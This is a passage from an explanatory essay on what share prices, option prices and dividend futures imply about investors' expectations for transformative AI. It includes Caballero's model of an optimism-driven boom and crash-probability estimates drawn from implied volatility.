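Deferring to the market means accepting that the price is fair without knowing what probability it reflects. This is a sensible default for someone with no special knowledge, though markets have no track record of pricing transformative AI. An investor can also defer partially. Someone who puts the probability at 30%, but gives the market's 10% three times as much weight as their own estimate, ends up at 15% and still values the company at 24% more than its price.

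The evidence left Dickens undecided, but someone undecided between two opinions can still think the shares are mispriced. If he had given equal weight to 2% and 30% for this company, his estimate would have been 16%, and he should have thought the shares cheap on average. To think the price fair, he would have to give the 30% opinion a weight of only about 29%.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people use "outside view" to mean much more than base rates, including extending trends, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound strange. Evidence that base rates improve forecasts does not show that these other methods do. Dickens's case that shares are overpriced is open to this complaint. The poor returns on expensive shares are a base rate, but his claim that a record market weight must be unsustainable is a rule of thumb about unusual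 things.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The easiest mistake is to adjust the market price for AI progress that investors already know about. If the market's 10% already includes a factor of 5 for recent progress, applying that factor to the odds again gives 36%, and the extra 26 points come from counting the same news twice. An investor can reasonably go above 10% because of information that others lack or a specific reason to think others have misread what they know, but not just because the models are improving quickly.

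Sceptics can make the same mistake by marking down the price because of the dot-com crash. Every professional investor has heard of that crash, so the price may already be lower because of it. Greenwood and colleagues' results are less prone to this problem than the story of any one boom, because they measure what happened to investors who bought at prices that already reflected such fears.

Someone might also count the same evidence twice, by treating a rise in Nvidia's shares as evidence that AI is working and then treating AI's success as evidence that the shares are cheap. Similarly, Nvidia's sales and its customers' spending on data centres are largely the same transactions, so they should not count as two separate signs of demand.

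### When high prices help to create what they predict

In the formula for p, share prices reflect the future of AI but do not change it. Caballero argues that an overvaluation can pay for equipment that permanently enlarges the economy, even though the valuation later falls. He begins by citing John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1931 that some of the investment before the 1929 crash had been wasteful but that the investment had still made the world much richer.

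In the model, the owners of capital want to save more as they get richer, so they will accept a lower return. In the long run the return they require is

R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is their wealth and θ measures how strongly wealth encourages saving. Normally, capital earns less as it accumulates, because each extra machine has fewer workers to run it. AI equipment removes this limit for a while by doing the workers' tasks. The earnings on each dollar of capital then stay level until AI runs short of power, data or tasks it can do.

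Suppose ρ is 10%, θ is 1, capital wears out at 5% a year, and it earns 7.5% a year before wear while AI is spreading. (These numbers are invented, and Caballero's own are also only illustrative.)

| Units of capital | Earnings that owners require, including wear | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 9 | 6% | 7.5% |

If the economy has less than three units of capital, that capital earns too little for owners to replace all of it, and the economy shrinks back to a state with little AI. Above three units, capital earns more than owners require, so they keep building until its earnings fall. The economy can therefore settle in either of two states. Investors who forecast correctly would never move the economy from the poorer state to the richer one, because the equipment needed along the way would not earn enough.

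Overoptimism can get the economy past the shortfall in returns. If investors overestimate what capital will earn, they bid up share prices and companies build faster. In this example, they have to overestimate the return by 5 percentage points when there is one unit of capital, by 2.5 points when there are two, and not at all once there are three. These figures exceed the shortfall in the table because only part of an overestimate carries over to the return that owners will accept.

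Meanwhile, disappointing results wear the optimism down. If investors start by imagining x₀ extra points, then after t years they imagine

x = x₀/(1 + h₀t)

where h₀ measures how quickly they learn. Starting from 8 points, it takes six years to fall to 5 if h₀ is 0.1, but only about 14 months if h₀ is 0.5. If companies have not yet installed more than one unit of capital by then, share prices drop suddenly and the economy drifts back to where it began. If they install three units before the optimism runs out, prices still come down, but the economy continues to grow.

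A boom therefore has a lasting effect only if AI can take over enough work, wealthy people save more as they get richer, and investors are optimistic enough for long enough. If wealth did not encourage saving (θ = 0), the economy would have only one long-run equilibrium and the boom would have no lasting effect. The original chips wear out in a few years, but a successful boom leaves the economy rich enough to keep replacing them.

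Even if the boom succeeds, the high price that investors paid for capital at the peak does not last, because capital sells for the same multiple of its replacement cost in both of the model's long-run states. Investors also give up consumption to pay for new capital. They gain from owning part of a larger economy, but they earn less than they expected. Wages never fall below their starting level and end up higher if the boom succeeds, although workers receive a smaller share of total income.

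That protection for workers depends on generous assumptions. Nobody in the model is unemployed, and investors pay for the boom by consuming less, so a crash bankrupts no lenders. The Bank of England's main worry about AI is what happens when companies borrow. Caballero also did not fit the model to data, so it cannot show whether the AI industry in 2026 has passed the point where its growth would sustain itself.

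Whether to call these high prices a bubble is partly a matter of taste. Caballero wrote in a June 2026 draft that "a price bubble" could have a permanent legacy, while the July version refers to an optimistic valuation. The July version adds that the same path could arise if investors judged an uncertain technology reasonably and were unlucky. Under either reading, a person can consistently think that AI shares cost too much and that their high prices are good for the economy.

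### What option prices imply about crashes

Option prices measure the likelihood of large price changes more directly, though only over a short period. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it pays out after a fall. Traders describe an option's price by its implied volatility, roughly how much the share would have to move in a typical year for the option to be worth its cost.

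In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Nvidia's implied volatility of about 60% to estimate that its shares had a 15% chance of falling by more than half within a year. He still held about half of his share investments in AI companies, because he thought the market underestimated AI's long-term effect. The formula allows this combination of views. Nvidia's shares did not halve in the following year, which was the more likely outcome under his estimate.

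A reader objected that the true figure was about 5%, based on the "delta" of the relevant put options. Delta is the change in an option's price when the share moves by $1, and traders often use it as a rough probability. But for a share this volatile, delta understates the chance that the share ends up low, so the two estimates were closer than they looked. With an implied volatility of 50%, close to what those puts showed, a standard formula gives a delta of 5% and a 13% chance that the share ends the year below half its starting price.

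By July 2026, traders expected unusually large swings in technology shares as worries about AI grew. Small companies' shares have usually had higher implied volatility than technology shares, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. That month, the implied volatility of technology shares was 6.6 points higher than that of small companies' shares, the widest such gap in five years, according to Cboe's *Hedging Demand Spikes Amid AI-Driven Market Rotation* (2026).

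For the market as a whole, Elm Wealth's *How Likely is a Stock Market Crash?* (2025) sets out a full calculation from December 2025:

1. A one-year put that paid out if the S&P 500 fell by more than 30% had an implied volatility of 29.8%. One at the current price had 18.8%. The average was 24.3%.
2. Sellers of crash insurance want a profit, so Elm Wealth cut this by a tenth, to 21.9%.
3. With an expected price rise of 4.5%, the index had a 4% chance of ending the year at least 30% lower.
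4. An index that touches that level is about as likely to recover as to fall further, so the chance of touching it at any point in the year was about twice as high, or 8%.

The estimate would have been 14% without the adjustments for risk. Elm Wealth admits that the size of the cut in the second step is a guess, but some cut is needed for the same reason that p is not a plain forecast. Falls of this size followed about 7% of starting dates over the past century. The same method gave an 11% chance that the index would rise by 30% at some point in the year, so large gains were slightly more likely than a crash.

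Implied volatility at the start of December 2026 was similar, at least over short periods. International Business Times' *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Just Made History* (2026) reported on 3 December that the VIX, which measures the volatility implied by one-month S&P 500 options, had dropped from 40 to below 19 in six trading days. If one-year options cost about the same as they had a year earlier, the chance of a 30% fall would again be about 8%. The same calculation with a volatility of 40% gives a chance of about 35%. Views of AI's long-run effect can't have changed that much in six days. Traders Magazine's *VIX Falls, but the Options Market Isn't Buying the Rebound* (2026) attributes most of one week's 12-point drop to the rise in share prices.

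Traders' concerns had already shifted several times that year. *SPX® Realized Skew Inverts as Traders Focus on Right Tail* (Xu, 2026) reported that in early May the market was at a record high and traders were paying more attention to large gains. By late July, demand for protection against a fall had jumped. In August, a New York University model put the chance of a financial crisis at 1%, its lowest reading since at least 2015. NYU Stern's *Measured Risk vs. Real-World Risk* (2026) warned at the time that measures based on volatility and option prices mainly describe how much prices have moved recently. Less than three months later, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% in a day.

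Options on single companies can isolate worries about AI better than the VIX can. OptionMetrics found that the price of protection against a sudden fall in the ten largest S&P 500 companies rose steadily in October 2025, but stayed fairly flat for the rest of the index. An hour before Nvidia reported its results on 17 November 2026, options implied a move of 8.5% in either direction, about twice the average move after its previous eight reports (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Reports in About an Hour*). A move of that size would change Nvidia's market value by about $300 billion, but it would be a response to one quarter's sales and forecasts.

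Most of these options expire too soon to show what investors think about transformative AI. The example company will eventually be worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. If evidence about which value is right arrived steadily over ten years, it would move the company's shares by roughly 22% in a typical year. If the shares already moved by 40% a year for other reasons, they would now move by about 46%. An analyst looking at the company's one-year options could not distinguish that small increase from ordinary uncertainty about sales.

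### What dividend futures imply about long-run profits

Dividend futures cover a longer period. Their buyers agree a price today and later receive the dividends that an index's companies pay in a particular year, up to about ten years away. CME Group's *The Growing Divide Between Equity Indices and Dividend Futures* compares these prices with share prices. By May 2026 the S&P 500 had risen 275% since 2016, but the dividends that traders priced in for the following decade had risen only 76%. Higher interest rates had reduced the present value of a dollar due in ten years from 83 cents to 67 cents, so the present value of those dividends had risen 56%. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, had risen 105% since April 2022, while the present value of five years of expected dividends had risen 53%.

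According to CME Group's *Why Are Investors Ebullient About Equities but Dour Over Dividends*, dividend futures implied that, after inflation, S&P 500 dividends would shrink and Nasdaq 100 dividends would hardly grow. Taken literally, these prices meant that traders expected no AI boom in dividends. But S&P 500 dividends have exceeded the futures prices in nearly every year since the contracts began in 2015, with the pandemic year of 2020 an exception. One likely reason is that banks sell the futures to hedge against losses on other products, which pushes the price below a fair forecast.

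High share prices and low dividend futures can both be correct, contrary to what CME Group argues, if companies pay out little in the next ten years and much more later. Yearly dividends are only about 1% of share prices, so even if they grew by 3% a year, the next ten years of dividends would be worth about a tenth of the index. The rest of the index's value depends on what happens after the futures end.

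The gap does not show that investors are counting on transformative AI either. It began to open around April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, as technology companies that pay small dividends became a larger part of the index. Companies can also spend cash on share buybacks or data centres instead of dividends. If investors gave AI a 10% chance of multiplying profits in the 2040s, share prices could rise a great deal while dividend futures barely moved.
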